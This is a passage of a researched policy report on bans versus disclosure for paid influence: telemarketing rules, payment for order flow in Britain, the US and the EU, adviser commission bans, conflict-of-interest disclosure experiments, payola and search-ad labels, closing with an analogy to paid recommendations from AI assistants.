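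This default protects people who never register, and it leaves no unregistered households for companies to call more often. It also shifts disputes to whether the person consented. Companies often claimed that someone had agreed in an online competition, so since October 2021 they have had to document each consent and keep the record for five years. Another change that year made most household energy contracts invalid unless they were in text form, so a seller cannot close the deal during the call.

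Germans still get illegal calls. The Federal Network Agency received almost 80,000 complaints in 2021, a record. That was about one per thousand inhabitants, compared with about 15 per thousand in the United States in fiscal 2021. Germany's opt-in rule may explain part of the difference, but the two countries collect complaints differently, and fraudsters abroad can find English speakers more easily than German speakers.

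### Britain's ban on pension cold calls

Britain had relied mainly on an opt-out register, the Telephone Preference Service. The debt charity StepChange cites a 2008 report that the service cut unwanted calls to registered numbers by about half, and later Ofcom research that put the reduction at about a third.

In January 2019 the government went further and banned unsolicited marketing calls about pensions, except from authorised financial firms and those who run pension schemes. Even these callers need the person's consent or an existing relationship that leads the person to expect such calls. People aged 55 and over had been able to withdraw their pension savings freely since 2015, which made them attractive targets for fraud.

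A ban on unsolicited calls about a whole subject is easier for the public to use than a do-not-call register. A person who gets an unexpected call about their pension can assume it is illegal and hang up, without having to remember whether they joined the register or once bought something from the company. The ban cannot stop fraudsters from calling, but it makes them easier to recognise. Its effect on losses is unclear because many pension frauds now begin with an online advertisement instead of a call.

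The early penalties were light. In 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the ban, fined the Swansea firm CPS Advisory £130,000 for making more than 100,000 illegal pension calls in the first four months of 2019. That was little more than £1 a call, while one successful pension transfer could be worth thousands. A 2025 law raised the maximum fine from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4% of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

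## What happened when regulators restricted payment for order flow?

Payment for order flow (PFOF) is money that a trading firm pays a broker for sending it customers' orders. Britain effectively banned it in 2012, when few brokers there relied on it. The United States has required brokers to disclose it since the 1990s, and it later provided most of the income of Robinhood, one of the country's best-known brokers. The European Union banned it in 2024 but let Germany, where it mattered most, wait until 30 June 2026.

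### How a free trade earns money

Suppose a customer uses a broker's app to buy 100 shares. On the stock exchanges, the highest price any buyer is offering (the bid) is $20.00, and the lowest price any seller is offering (the ask) is $20.04. The four-cent gap is the spread. Its midpoint, $20.02, is a rough measure of what the share is worth at that moment.

1. The broker sends the order to a wholesaler, a trading firm that fills small investors' orders itself instead of passing them to an exchange.
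2. The wholesaler sells the customer the shares at $20.032, which is 0.8 cents better than the exchange's price. Brokers call this difference price improvement.
3. The wholesaler has sold at 1.2 cents above the midpoint, so its gross margin on 100 shares is $1.20.
4. It pays the broker 0.2 cents a share, or $0.20, and keeps $1.00. Out of this it has to cover its costs, and its losses if the price rises before it can replace the shares.

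A customer who bought 100 shares on the exchange at $20.04 would have paid $2.00 more than at the midpoint price. In the example, $0.80 of that goes to the customer, $0.20 to the broker and $1.00 to the wholesaler.

The wholesaler can beat the exchange's price because small investors rarely know anything that the market doesn't. CFA Institute's *Payment for Order Flow in the United Kingdom* (2016), a study by the professional body for investment analysts, explains that this makes their orders valuable. On an exchange, a firm offering shares at $20.04 may be selling to a hedge fund that has good reason to expect the price to reach $20.50.

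### The conflict of interest and the defence

The wholesaler in the example gives up $1.00 to win the order and has no reason to care how the customer and the broker split it. If the broker demanded $0.80 and left the customer $0.20, the customer would pay $20.038 a share, and the wholesaler would still keep $1.00. The customer would be 60 cents worse off and would probably never notice.

In December 2020, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, found that Robinhood had accepted less price improvement for its customers in return for higher payments from wholesalers. It also found that a wholesaler had told the company that large brokers typically obtained four times as much in price improvement for their customers as they took in payments. The SEC calculated that the arrangement cost Robinhood's customers $34.1 million, even after counting the commissions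 they had saved. Robinhood paid $65 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Defenders of PFOF say customers gain overall. In the example, a $5 commission would cost the customer far more than the 60 cents. Brokers also have a legal duty, known as best execution, to seek the best result for their customers. In *Banning payment for order flow is an EU blunder* (Thieullent, 2026), the head of a trading-software company argues that critics confuse an incentive with a result, because wholesalers compete for these orders and often beat the exchange's price.

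Some brokers offer commission-free trading without PFOF, which weakens the argument about commissions. Fidelity, one of the largest American brokers, charges no commission on share trades and takes no PFOF for them. In Britain, Freetrade and Trading 212 have offered commission-free trading without it, earning money from currency conversion, subscriptions and interest. The industry as a whole does not need PFOF to offer free trades, though a small broker with no other business may.

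Price improvement is also hard to interpret because brokers measure it against exchange prices, which wholesaling may itself worsen. When wholesalers take small investors' orders, a larger share of the traders left on exchanges are well informed, and the firms quoting there may widen their spreads to protect themselves.

Customers can also lose when they place a limit order, an offer to trade only at a stated price. CFA Institute gives the example of a share quoted at $20.00 to $20.01, where wholesalers improve the price by a hundredth of a cent per share. An investor who makes 99 trades of 100 shares gains a cent on each, or $0.99 in total. If a wholesaler then steps ahead of that investor's one limit order, leaving it unfilled, and the investor has to accept the price on the other side of the spread, the trade costs an extra $1.00.

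### Britain acts before brokers depend on the money

For most small share orders, British brokers asked several market makers (firms that stand ready to buy and sell) for a price, and the customer had about 30 seconds to accept the best one. The market makers competed on price and did not pay the broker. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), Britain's regulator at the time, was mainly worried about LIFFE, the London futures and options exchange, where brokers had begun taking payments from market makers.

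No reliable figure exists for British brokers' dependence on PFOF, but it was probably well under 10%, which would make this an early restriction. The FSA consulted on its plans in late 2011 and received 34 responses. According to the FSA's *Summary of feedback received*, most came from the options and derivatives market, where brokers defended the payments, while the few share-market firms that responded supported the regulator.

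The FSA's *Guidance on the practice of ‘Payment for Order Flow’* (2012) did not formally prohibit the payments. It explained how existing rules applied to them. A broker could take a payment only if it passed three tests:

1. The payment did not impair the broker's duty to act in the client's best interests.
2. The broker told the client the amount, clearly and before the trade.
3. The payment was designed to improve the service to the client.

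The FSA thought the third test was nearly impossible to pass because the obvious benefit went to the broker. It also asked why a market maker that already offered the best price would need to pay for orders. One answer is that brokers who control where orders go can demand payment even from the firm with the best price, but this doesn't show that the payment helps the customer.

The guidance was effective at reducing PFOF. When the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which replaced the FSA, checked 36 firms, it found that many had stopped taking PFOF after the guidance and others had stopped shortly before its visit. A few had continued under their own definition of the term. The FCA rejected this early attempt at circumvention in 2014 and threatened enforcement.

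The effect on prices is much less clear. CFA Institute took two days of trading a month in 50 London-listed shares and compared each trade worth less than £7,000 with the best price then quoted on the London Stock Exchange. For the larger companies, it found:

| Price the investor got | 2010 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than the best quote | 3.3% of trades | 3.7% |
| Equal to the best quote | 67.3% | 91.9% |
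| Better than the best quote | 29.4% | 4.4% |

CFA Institute welcomes the shift toward trades at the best quoted price because it rewards firms that publish good prices, which everyone else relies on. But those trades replaced ones at better prices than the quote, and the share of trades at worse prices hardly changed. Spreads on larger companies' shares had narrowed by 2014, though, which made trading at the quoted price cheaper.

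The guidance may have had little effect on these results. PFOF had never been common in British share trading, and some firms may have changed their behaviour before May 2012. In France, where brokers had never used PFOF much, about 92% of small trades in large companies' shares also took place at the best quote in 2014. The study doesn't show that British investors gained from the guidance, or that it caused the damage defenders of PFOF would predict.

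### Disclosure in the United States

American wholesalers were paying brokers for orders by the 1980s. Bernard Madoff's firm helped to popularise the practice by paying about a cent a share. In 1994 the SEC required brokers to disclose the payments rather than banning them. Brokers had to explain their policy when a customer opened an account and every year after that, and to note on trade confirmations that they took such payments. In 2000 the SEC also required brokers to report quarterly on where they sent orders.

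PFOF kept growing. Robinhood launched a commission-free trading app in 2015, and in October 2019 Charles Schwab, TD Ameritrade, E\*Trade and Fidelity cut commissions on share trades to zero within ten days of one another. Brokers received about $2.5 billion in PFOF in 2020. The required disclosures showed customers that the payments existed, but a customer who saw only their own trade could not tell whether another broker would have got them a better price. Despite the rules, Robinhood left PFOF out of an explanation on its website of how it made money, which was another part of the SEC's case against it.

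The best evidence on American prices comes from an experiment in *The “Actual Retail Price” of Equity Trades*. Schwarz, Barber and colleagues (2025) opened six accounts at five brokers and placed 85,000 orders, sending the same order through the different accounts at the same time. The average cost of buying and then selling a share ranged from 0.07% to 0.46% of its value, depending on the account. An investor who bought and sold $1,000 of shares would have lost between 70 cents and $4.60, before any commission.

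Differences in PFOF did not explain this range. The wholesalers systematically gave different brokers different prices for identical trades. The payments are also small compared with the gap of 0.39 percentage points between the best and worst accounts. At 0.2 cents on a $20 share, as in the example above, PFOF comes to about 0.02% for buying and selling together.

WashU Olin's *Study finds ‘astonishing’ differences in brokers’ pricing of stock trades* (2022) reports the researchers' estimate that each hundredth of a percentage point in these price gaps costs American retail investors $2.8 billion a year.

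Brokers could close some of the gap by choosing wholesalers more carefully. *Who Is Minding the Store?* (Huang, Jorion and colleagues, 2024) studied 150,000 trades and found that some wholesalers were consistently more expensive than others for the same broker's customers, yet most brokers hardly changed where they sent orders. In a simulation, choosing wholesalers by their past prices cut trading costs by 34%. When a new wholesaler entered the market, existing ones reduced their customers' costs by 14%.

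These two studies weaken the case that PFOF is the main reason customers get poor prices. They don't rule out that it makes prices worse, because they compare brokers within a market that wholesalers already dominate and cannot show what prices would be if nobody could pay for orders. A broker that doesn't monitor its wholesalers closely may also have less reason to start doing so if they are paying it.

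### The proposals that the SEC withdrew

In January 2021 the broker Robinhood stopped customers from buying shares in GameStop, a video-game retailer, during a surge in its price. The anger that followed drew attention to how Robinhood made money. That August the SEC's chairman, Gary Gensler, said a ban on payment for order flow was "on the table".

By then, a ban would have come late for Robinhood, which had earned 75% of its 2020 revenue from PFOF and similar payments for cryptocurrency trades. Orders for shares brought in 26% of revenue, and most of the rest of that 75% came from options, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price. Larger brokers earned much of their income from interest on customers' cash and other services, and Schwab got roughly a tenth of its revenue from PFOF in 2021. The industry average was therefore far lower than Robinhood's share.

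In December 2022 the SEC proposed four rules, none of which would have banned PFOF. One would have made brokers put many small share orders into an auction, where other traders could compete to fill them, before a wholesaler could take them. The SEC estimated that this would save investors about $1.5 billion a year. Another would have set a federal best-execution standard, with extra duties for brokers that took PFOF. The other two concerned the size of the steps in which share prices move and data on execution quality.

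Brokers and wholesalers fought the first two proposals. In March 2023 Schwab and Citadel Securities, the largest wholesaler, joined the New York Stock Exchange in a letter urging the SEC to drop them. The exchange signed even though it competes with wholesalers for orders. All three supported better disclosure and some change to price steps. Brokers and wholesalers also argued that the auctions might give customers worse prices than they already got.

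Independent researchers also had doubts. Huang and colleagues told the SEC that stronger best-execution duties could help, but that it was unclear whether constantly switching between wholesalers would lower overall execution quality.

In 2024 the SEC adopted the disclosure changes and the smaller price steps, which left PFOF in place, but it never voted on the other two rules. President Trump's return to office brought a new chairman, Paul Atkins, and in June 2025 the SEC withdrew those two, along with a dozen unrelated proposals. The change of government is the immediate explanation, but the proposals had been out for two and a half years by then, and strong opposition from the industry had given the SEC reason to begin with the less disputed rules.

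### Who wanted a European ban?

The European Union's ban had support from both regulators and businesses. The Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) already prohibited PFOF in the Netherlands and said an EU-wide ban would stop brokers in other member states from using PFOF when serving Dutch investors. Stock exchanges, which stood to win back orders, also wanted a ban. *The issue of payment for order flow* (2021), a paper by the Federation of European Securities Exchanges (FESE), argues that PFOF replaces competition on prices with competition to pay brokers.

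The opposition was strongest in Germany. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *PFOF is gone, the conflict of interest isn’t* (2026), much small-scale trading there had moved from the main exchanges to specialist venues, which used PFOF to compete for orders. Smartphone brokers, or neobrokers, such as Trade Republic and Scalable Capital relied on the payments to keep fees at around €1 a trade. For banks with many other sources of income, PFOF was minor. Overall, the firms the ban covered probably depended little on PFOF, but the neobrokers had built their business around it.

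The German government opposed a complete ban during the negotiations. In June 2023 negotiators agreed to prohibit PFOF immediately in most of the EU but allow it until 30 June 2026 in countries where it was more common, according to the European Parliament's *Agreement on better access to market data and robust EU market infrastructures*.

The resulting law is Article 39a of the EU's regulation on financial markets, which the European regulator ESMA publishes in its online rulebook. It bars firms acting for retail clients from taking any fee, commission or other benefit from a third party for sending those clients' orders to a particular venue. A country could delay the ban only if its firms already took such payments, and only for clients in that country. Only Germany did so. Its exemption began on 29 June 2024, three months after the EU ban. According to the title of PwC Plus' *Aufsichtsmitteilung*,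 the German regulator, BaFin, did not at first pursue breaches on orders from Germany.

### What European regulators found about prices

While the EU was debating the ban, Trade Republic sponsored an academic study that found its model gave customers better prices than Xetra, the main German electronic exchange. Three national regulators then examined prices for themselves, using the trading records that firms must report to them.

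AFM's *Assessing the quality of executions on trading venues* (2022) looked at trades in Dutch shares. It compared each one with trades in the same share, in the same second, on ten other venues. If a customer paid more than the highest price on any of them, or sold for less than the lowest, it counted the trade as worse. This method favours the venue under test, since a price can be poor and still fall within the range. The study also measured the average loss against Euronext Amsterdam:

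| Venue | Trades at a worse price than on the ten others | Average loss on a €3,000 trade |
|---|---|---|
| First PFOF venue | 69% | €1.44 |
| Second PFOF venue | 82% | €3.46 |
| Venue without PFOF | 22% | €0.24 |

Some critics said the AFM should have used quoted prices instead of completed trades. The AFM repeated the analysis with quoted prices and got similar results.

Spain's regulator, CNMV, applied the Dutch method to one zero-commission broker's trades in Spanish shares in the first half of 2021. *Payment for order flow* (2022) found that 86% of the comparable trades got a worse price than on any of the comparison venues, at an average cost of €1.09 per €1,000. Only 4,676 of the 41,444 trades (11%) were comparable, because the rest had no counterpart elsewhere in the same second. The result therefore describes busy moments and leaves out any trading while the main exchanges were closed.

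BaFin (2022) was more favourable, finding that PFOF venues mostly benefited customers on smaller orders. It studied German shares, which made up almost 30% of trades on the venues it examined, and counted the venues' fees as well as the price.

Fees explain much of the disagreement. The Dutch and Spanish studies left them out, and a fixed fee matters most on a small trade. Suppose that a PFOF broker's prices are worse by 0.115%, as on the second Dutch venue, but that it charges €5 less per order than a traditional broker. The two cost the same when

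order size × 0.00115 = €5

which gives an order of about €4,350. Below that size the customer does better with the PFOF broker, and above it with the traditional one. On a €20,000 order, the poorer price would cost €23 and save only €5 in fees. The shares may matter too, because a German venue can probably follow the price of a German share on Xetra more closely than that of a Spanish share in Madrid.

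Another study, *Impact of PFOF on Market Quality* by Elsas, Johanning and Theissen, tested whether PFOF harms the market as a whole. It reports an experiment that switched off PFOF for ten shares and sent more orders from small investors to Xetra. The experiment found no statistically significant increase in how liquid or informative trading there was. Ten shares are a small sample, and one broker's orders may be too few to change a large exchange. Trade Republic, which had an obvious interest in the result, hosts the paper on its website.

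The regulators' findings support the case that a ban benefits people who make large trades, but are less convincing for someone investing €500 at a time. For that person, a ban is worthwhile only if brokers don't replace payment for order flow with higher fees.

### What German brokers did next

On 22 July 2026, three weeks after the German exemption ended, BaFin published a notice on which replacements for PFOF it would accept. It looks at where the money comes from and what it is for, whatever the contract calls it. This test of economic substance is an attempt to prevent circumvention. PwC Legal's *Germany’s PFOF ban is now fully in force* (2026) describes three arrangements that fail it:

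- **Payment through the customer's account.** A market maker credits, say, €2 to the customer. The account passes the €2 to the broker, which cuts its order fee by the same amount. The broker still earns more by choosing a market maker that pays.
- **An extra firm in the chain.** The customer's broker passes the order to a second firm, which takes the payment and says that its client is a professional firm, so the ban does not apply. BaFin looks at who placed the original order.
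- **An inflated fee within a group.** A trading venue belonging to the same group as the broker charges a "settlement fee" far above its costs, and the broker receives the money as a share of the venue's profit.

A&O Shearman reports that these schemes had been circulating in the market for some time, and blames most of them on firms that started preparing too late. Some firms had still not finished their compliance work well after the deadline, despite knowing the date for three years. Brokers are not allowed to take PFOF even if they pass all of it on to the customer. This seemingly harsh rule spares BaFin from having to check whether each customer got the money.

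BaFin allows a broker to trade directly with its own customers. In the American example, a broker that took over the wholesaler's role would keep the whole $1.20 margin instead of receiving a $0.20 payment. It would also bear the risk of holding shares, need more capital, and have to show every year that its prices compared well with those on other venues. BaFin accepts this model because the broker earns the income by taking risk itself.

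The exemption had given the largest neobrokers time to prepare for this by finding other income. Scalable Capital announced its own trading venue, the European Investor Exchange, with the Hannover stock exchange in late 2024 and now acts as a market maker on it. A Trade Republic subsidiary received a licence for a trading venue in January 2026, as heise online's *Trade Republic receives license for its own trading venue* (2026) reports. Both companies had also obtained full banking licences, and Trade Republic was earning fees from a payment card.

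Simmons & Simmons' *PFOF Ban* (2026), a law firm's commentary, expects BaFin's interpretation to benefit the larger neobrokers and the operators of trading venues, while smaller firms struggle to adapt. A late restriction can strengthen the companies that used the practice most if only they can afford the permitted replacement.

Optiver warned before the deadline, in *PFOF is going away, but the problem isn’t*, that brokers with their own venues might reduce competition further, because an affiliated market maker could get the orders without paying for them. Optiver is a market maker and would gain if those orders went to venues where it could compete for them, but the brokers have just as strong an interest in keeping them. Optiver's argument still has force, because a broker that sets the price has much the same reason to give the customer a poor one as a broker that chose a wholesaler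 for its payments.

*Trade Republic Responds to the PFOF Shutdown and Reinventing Itself* (Nemitz, 2026) reports that the broker kept its low fee of €1 an order after the ban and introduced a system that compares prices on several exchanges and uses the best one. Customers who want to choose the exchange themselves pay €2. Trade Republic is only one large broker, and others may have raised their fees. The Dutch and Spanish regulators could repeat their comparisons on the new venues to find out whether customers now get better prices.

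*Neobroker und ETF-Bestandsprovisionen* (Biesenbach and Dipoli Wieser, 2026) reports that neobrokers are also considering annual payments from the companies whose exchange-traded funds their customers hold. These would resemble the commissions that fund companies pay financial advisers. BaFin's notice does not settle whether brokers may accept them.

### Britain reconsiders

As Germany was completing its ban, Britain began to reconsider its own. In March 2026 the FCA announced a review of its position on PFOF. In its *Wholesale Markets Regulatory Priorities* (2026), the FCA also promises to look for changes to its conduct rules that would support economic growth. It told The TRADE (*FCA eyes potential payment for order flow shake up*, 2026) that it would publish any proposals "in due course". Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, named PFOF among the contested questions on which firms have different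 interests.

The British restriction has lasted 14 years and hardly any firm depends on the income it forbids, yet it has still come under review. Brokers and trading firms can see what payment for order flow earns in the United States, so they have a reason to seek repeal even though the rule doesn't threaten any income they now have. Because the FSA acted through guidance, the FCA could also relax much of its position without a new law from Parliament.

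## When advisers are paid by sellers, does a ban work better than disclosure?

People follow a financial adviser's recommendation because they can't easily judge the product themselves. If the product's maker pays the adviser, the client is in much the same position as someone who asks an AI assistant what to buy while a seller pays for the answer. Britain, the Netherlands and Australia all banned such commissions around 2013, and the European Commission dropped a plan for an EU-wide ban ten years later. American regulators have mostly relied on disclosure for paid songs on the radio and paid search results.

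### How commission biases advice

Suppose that a client has £50,000 to invest for ten years. Two funds hold the same shares, which return 5% a year before charges.

| | Fund A | Fund B |
|---|---|---|
| Annual charge | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Part of the charge that goes to the adviser | 0.75% | 0.1% |
| Adviser's commission in the first year | £375 | £50 |
| Client's savings after ten years | £70,530 | £77,650 |

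The adviser earns £325 more in the first year by recommending Fund A, and the recommendation costs the client about £7,100 over ten years. The fund company takes its charge out of the client's savings instead of sending a bill, so the advice looks free.

Fund B could win more sales by paying a higher commission, but it would have to raise its charges to cover the expense. Competition can therefore make products more expensive. In research for the British regulator in 2009, the consultancy Oxera found that much of the competition between product companies was aimed at persuading advisers rather than investors. *The case for banning commissions* (2019), by the European consumers' organisation BEUC, reports that people posing as customers often received unsuitable recommendations.

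Britain had required advisers to disclose commission since 1995. But a client who learns that the adviser will earn £375 still doesn't know that a cheaper fund exists, or that it would pay the adviser only £50.

### What happened in Britain and the Netherlands

The FSA began its Retail Distribution Review in 2006. From the end of 2012, advisers could not take commission on new investment sales and had to agree a charge with the client instead. They also needed higher qualifications. Commission had been the main income of most advisers, so the restriction came late. The FSA softened it by letting them keep commission on many earlier sales and, according to the trade magazine Money Management, giving them around four years to prepare.

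The FCA's *Post-implementation review of the Retail Distribution Review* (2014) found that sales of products that had paid high commissions fell, while sales of those that had paid little or nothing rose. For example, sales of tracker funds, which copy a share index at low cost, rose from about £400 million in 2012 to £1 billion at the beginning of 2013 (BEUC, 2019). Trackers were also becoming popular in countries that allowed commission, but the FCA's consultants thought the shift around the start of the ban was too abrupt for other causes to explain fully.

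Product charges fell by at least the amount of the old commissions. Advisers' fees rose for at least some clients, and the FCA could not tell whether the total cost of investing had risen or fallen. Many clients did not understand what they were paying, which made it hard to shop around.

Several banks closed or cut back their advice services before the ban began, partly for other reasons. According to Investment Executive, a Canadian trade publication, the FCA's second evaluation in 2020 found that adviser numbers had risen about 4% from 35,000 in 2012. Many advisers had already left by then, so counting from 2012 makes the change look better than it was. The number of adults receiving advice grew from 3.1 million in 2017 to 4.1 million in 2020, but those figures start four years after the ban and don't measure how many people lost advice because of it.

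The ban probably left some people with small savings without advice. If a recommendation costs £1,000 to prepare, the fee is 2% of a £50,000 investment but 20% of a £5,000 one. Under the commission system, wealthier clients had helped cover the cost of serving poorer ones. The FCA thought advisers turned few people away, because most had room for more clients. Other people would not pay the full price, which the FCA argued may be a sensible choice for someone with little to invest.

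That argument is reasonable for an individual, but many of these people would have bought advice if it had been cheaper. Ring (2016), in *The retail distribution review*, concluded that the reform had reduced commission bias but left many consumers' needs unmet. Since April 2026, Britain has allowed "targeted support", in which a firm suggests a product for a group of people in similar circumstances.

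The new fees also created incentives. Most firms charged only if the client invested, so an adviser might still hesitate to tell someone to pay off their mortgage first. King reports in *FCA warns of 'significant price clustering'* that by 2020 firms were giving 90% of clients ongoing advice. Clients often pay for this with a yearly percentage of their savings, much as they once paid commission. However, they can see and cancel the fee, and it does not depend on which fund company the adviser chooses.

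The Netherlands acted after insurers sold millions of investment policies with high and poorly explained charges. It banned sellers from paying advisers for mortgages, life insurance and other complex products from 2013, and for investment services from 2014. A government evaluation in 2018 was broadly favourable, although having to pay directly put some people off taking advice. Oxera (2015) doubted the value of blanket bans, because the countries it compared had different problems.

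### Australia's exemptions

Australia banned commissions on new investment sales from July 2013, after the collapse of the advice firm Storm Financial cost many of its clients their savings. Labor passed the law, then lost the election that September. The new conservative government wanted to exempt "general advice", which ignores a client's circumstances. The exemption would have let bank staff earn commission for promoting products as long as they avoided personal recommendations.

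The government made the change by regulation in July 2014. By then a Senate inquiry had exposed serious misconduct by financial planners at the Commonwealth Bank, one of the country's largest. The Senate struck down the regulations in November, after two senators who had supported them changed their minds.

Another exemption, which lasted longer, let advisers keep receiving commission on products they had sold before the ban. This gave them a reason to leave clients in old, expensive funds. In February 2019, a public inquiry into banking led by the former judge Kenneth Hayne recommended ending these payments. Parliament voted that year to end them from January 2021. Advisers can still receive commission on life insurance, up to a cap.

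The number of Australian advisers has dropped from about 28,000 in 2018 to fewer than 16,000, and fees have risen steeply. Opponents of bans often cite these figures, but adviser numbers kept growing for five years after Australia banned new commissions. New qualification requirements and the large banks' withdrawal from advice fit the timing of the fall better than the ban does, though the end of the old commissions probably contributed.

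### The European Union's retreat

Since 2018 EU law has barred advisers who call themselves independent from keeping commission. A bank can avoid this rule by not calling its advice independent. In December 2022 Mairead McGuinness, the European commissioner for financial services, was considering a general ban on commissions. She wrote that products with commissions cost investors about 35% more on average than products without them.

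Germany's finance minister, Christian Lindner, opposed the plan, as did Austria. Banks and insurers warned that people with modest savings would lose access to advice. The Netherlands, which had already banned payments from sellers to advisers, supported it. Dutch firms had no such income to lose, and a European rule would have imposed the same limits on their foreign competitors.

In Germany about 40,000 licensed investment intermediaries could take commission, while only a few hundred people held the licence for fee-only advice. Many of the commission-taking intermediaries probably earned most of their income that way. Banks depended on commission less because they also earn interest on loans, but there is no reliable figure for the industry as a whole.

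In May 2023 the Commission proposed banning commissions only on sales made without advice, and reviewing the case for a wider ban three years later. The member states rejected even the smaller ban (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Retail investment package*), then reached a deal with the Parliament in December 2025. According to a summary by the law firm Linklaters, *EU Retail Investment Strategy*, the deal would impose stricter tests on commissions, require firms to assess whether products offer value for money, and let each country adopt its own ban. Luxembourg's bankers' association listed its "key advocacy wins" in *EU reaches political agreement on the Retail Investment Strategy* (ABBL, 2025).

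The deal still needed Parliament's approval, which most people expected to be a formality. EFAMA, the fund industry's trade body, used its *Open letter to MEPs on RIS* to ask members to reject the text as complicated and likely to fragment the market. Parliament rejected it by 300 votes to 286 on 12 November 2026. Members approved only a separate regulation on the information sheets that investors receive, according to EPRS's *Plenary round-up* (2026). The rejected directive is now with the member states, and commissions remain legal in most of the EU.

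The fund industry's lobbying, which Mulder (2026) blames in the public affairs newsletter *EU Friday*, explains only part of the European Parliament's vote against the deal. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *EU-Parlament stimmt gegen neue Schutzregeln für Kleinanleger* reports that most of the opposition came from the Left, the Greens and the Social Democrats, and that a leading Social Democrat complained that the commission ban was missing. Some conservatives voted against the deal because they thought it too bureaucratic. The industry had weakened the proposal, so the deal also lost the support of people who wanted a ban.

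### The coin-jar experiment

Disclosure can fail even when people read it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) ran an experiment with 147 students, some acting as estimators and the others as advisers. Estimators saw each of six jars of coins from about three feet away for ten seconds and guessed its value. Advisers examined the jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and gave an estimator a written suggestion.

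Estimators earned up to $5 for an accurate guess. One group of advisers earned money on the same scale. The other two groups earned more if the estimator guessed too high, up to $5.50 for an overestimate of more than $5. In one of those two groups, a note in large type under the adviser's suggestion told the estimator how the adviser earned money.

| Average per round | Adviser rewarded for accuracy | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
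|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure made estimators more sceptical, but not enough to offset the increase in advisers' suggestions. Advisers raised their suggestions by $4, while estimators' guesses fell only about $2.50 further below those suggestions. Cain and colleagues write that advisers may have exaggerated because they expected estimators to discount what they said, or because they felt less guilty about misleading somebody who had been warned.

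The effect on earnings just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the increase in errors was clearly significant. Participants also tended to underestimate the value of the jars, which held $18.16 on average, so the average guess with disclosure was almost exactly right even though individual guesses were further off than without disclosure.

Cain's doctoral dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, reports a follow-up that used house prices, which participants could judge better than coin jars, and kept each adviser with the same estimator for four rounds. On average, advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,500, those with a hidden conflict $236,137, and those who had to disclose their conflict $255,394. The exaggeration therefore also occurred outside the coin-jar task and when advisers dealt with the same person repeatedly.

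Other experiments have found more benefit from disclosure, especially when advisers risked punishment or a bad reputation. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure works best in experiments where it is unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Real advisers are often biased without knowing it, and clients find it hard to correct for a bias that the adviser sincerely denies.

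Whether disclosure helps seems to depend most on whether people can get other advice. Robertson, a law professor, found that disclosure helped people who could also consult an unbiased adviser. It could hurt people whose adviser had a conflict but gave good advice, because they discounted that advice needlessly. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) likewise found that people corrected better for biased advice when they saw it next to unbiased advice.

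Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites research on American states that required public disclosure of drug companies' payments to doctors. Payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 but rose for those who had accepted more. Disclosure may have embarrassed only the doctors with little at stake.

### Payola and the missing announcement

Record companies got around a 1927 American rule that required stations to announce who had paid for a programme. They paid disc jockeys to play particular songs, a practice known as payola. Listeners thought the disc jockeys had chosen the songs on their merits or because they were popular.

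House hearings in 1959 and 1960 made payola a national scandal. One Chicago disc jockey testified to taking $22,000 to play a single record. Alan Freed, one of the country's best-known disc jockeys, lost his job and later pleaded guilty to commercial bribery. In 1960 Congress made undisclosed payments a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

Record companies could still legally pay for airplay if the station announced the payment. Few stations wanted to do so, because listeners give less weight to a station's choice of song once they know the record company paid for it. The disclosure rule therefore worked almost as a ban for stations that obeyed it, and gave others a strong reason to hide the money.

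By the 1980s record companies were paying independent promoters, who paid stations or their staff. Two decades later New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, found that record companies were giving stations trips, electronics and money for expenses in return for airplay. The four largest record companies paid about $31 million in settlements in 2005 and 2006, and four radio groups paid the federal government $12.5 million in 2007.

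The economist Ronald Coase argued that payola had helped small record companies compete, and that established music publishers attacked it for that reason. Even if he was right, listeners could not take into account payments they did not know about.

### Labels on search results

Search engines began selling places in their results in the late 1990s. After the campaign group Commercial Alert complained, FTC staff wrote to search companies in June 2002 and asked them to distinguish paid results from unpaid ones with clear and conspicuous labels. The FTC staff took no formal action.

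In June 2013 the staff wrote again, to seven general search engines and 17 that specialised in areas such as shopping and travel. The labels had become harder to notice since 2002, and some of the shading behind advertisements was too pale for many people to see. The staff recommended stronger shading or borders and a readable label directly before the advertisement. They also said that services that read results aloud should speak the disclosure.

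Many users missed the labels. In 2005 the Pew Research Center reported that only 38% of American search users knew that some results were paid and others were not, and about one in six said they could always tell which were which. The FTC's 2013 letter cited a survey in which nearly half of users did not recognise advertisements at the top of the page. In 2015 Ofcom showed adults and children a page of Google results on which an orange "Ad" box marked the paid ones. About half of the adults recognised these as advertisements, but only 31% of children aged 12 to 15 did.

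In a small experiment in 2017, FTC staff found that clearer labels made people more likely to recognise advertisements, though some still missed them. But a search company earns more when people click on advertisements, so it has little reason to keep improving the labels. The FTC's letters were only guidance, and Google has since changed the colour and wording of its labels several times.

### When is disclosure enough?

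Disclosure is most useful when users can compare a paid message with a separate, unpaid one. This is nearly the case on a search page, where someone who notices the label can scroll down to results that nobody paid for, and a bad click usually wastes only a few seconds. Even so, the label has to be much more prominent than companies have tended to make it, and children need more protection than a label gives them.

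Financial advice lacks most of these advantages. The client gets one recommendation, cannot see what an adviser without commissions would have chosen, and may not discover the loss for decades. British advisers disclosed their commissions for 17 years, yet sales still shifted noticeably when the commissions ended. In the United States, disclosing payment for order flow did not stop the payments. The AI Advertising Disclosure Act, a bill in the US Congress, would still rely on disclosure for AI assistants.

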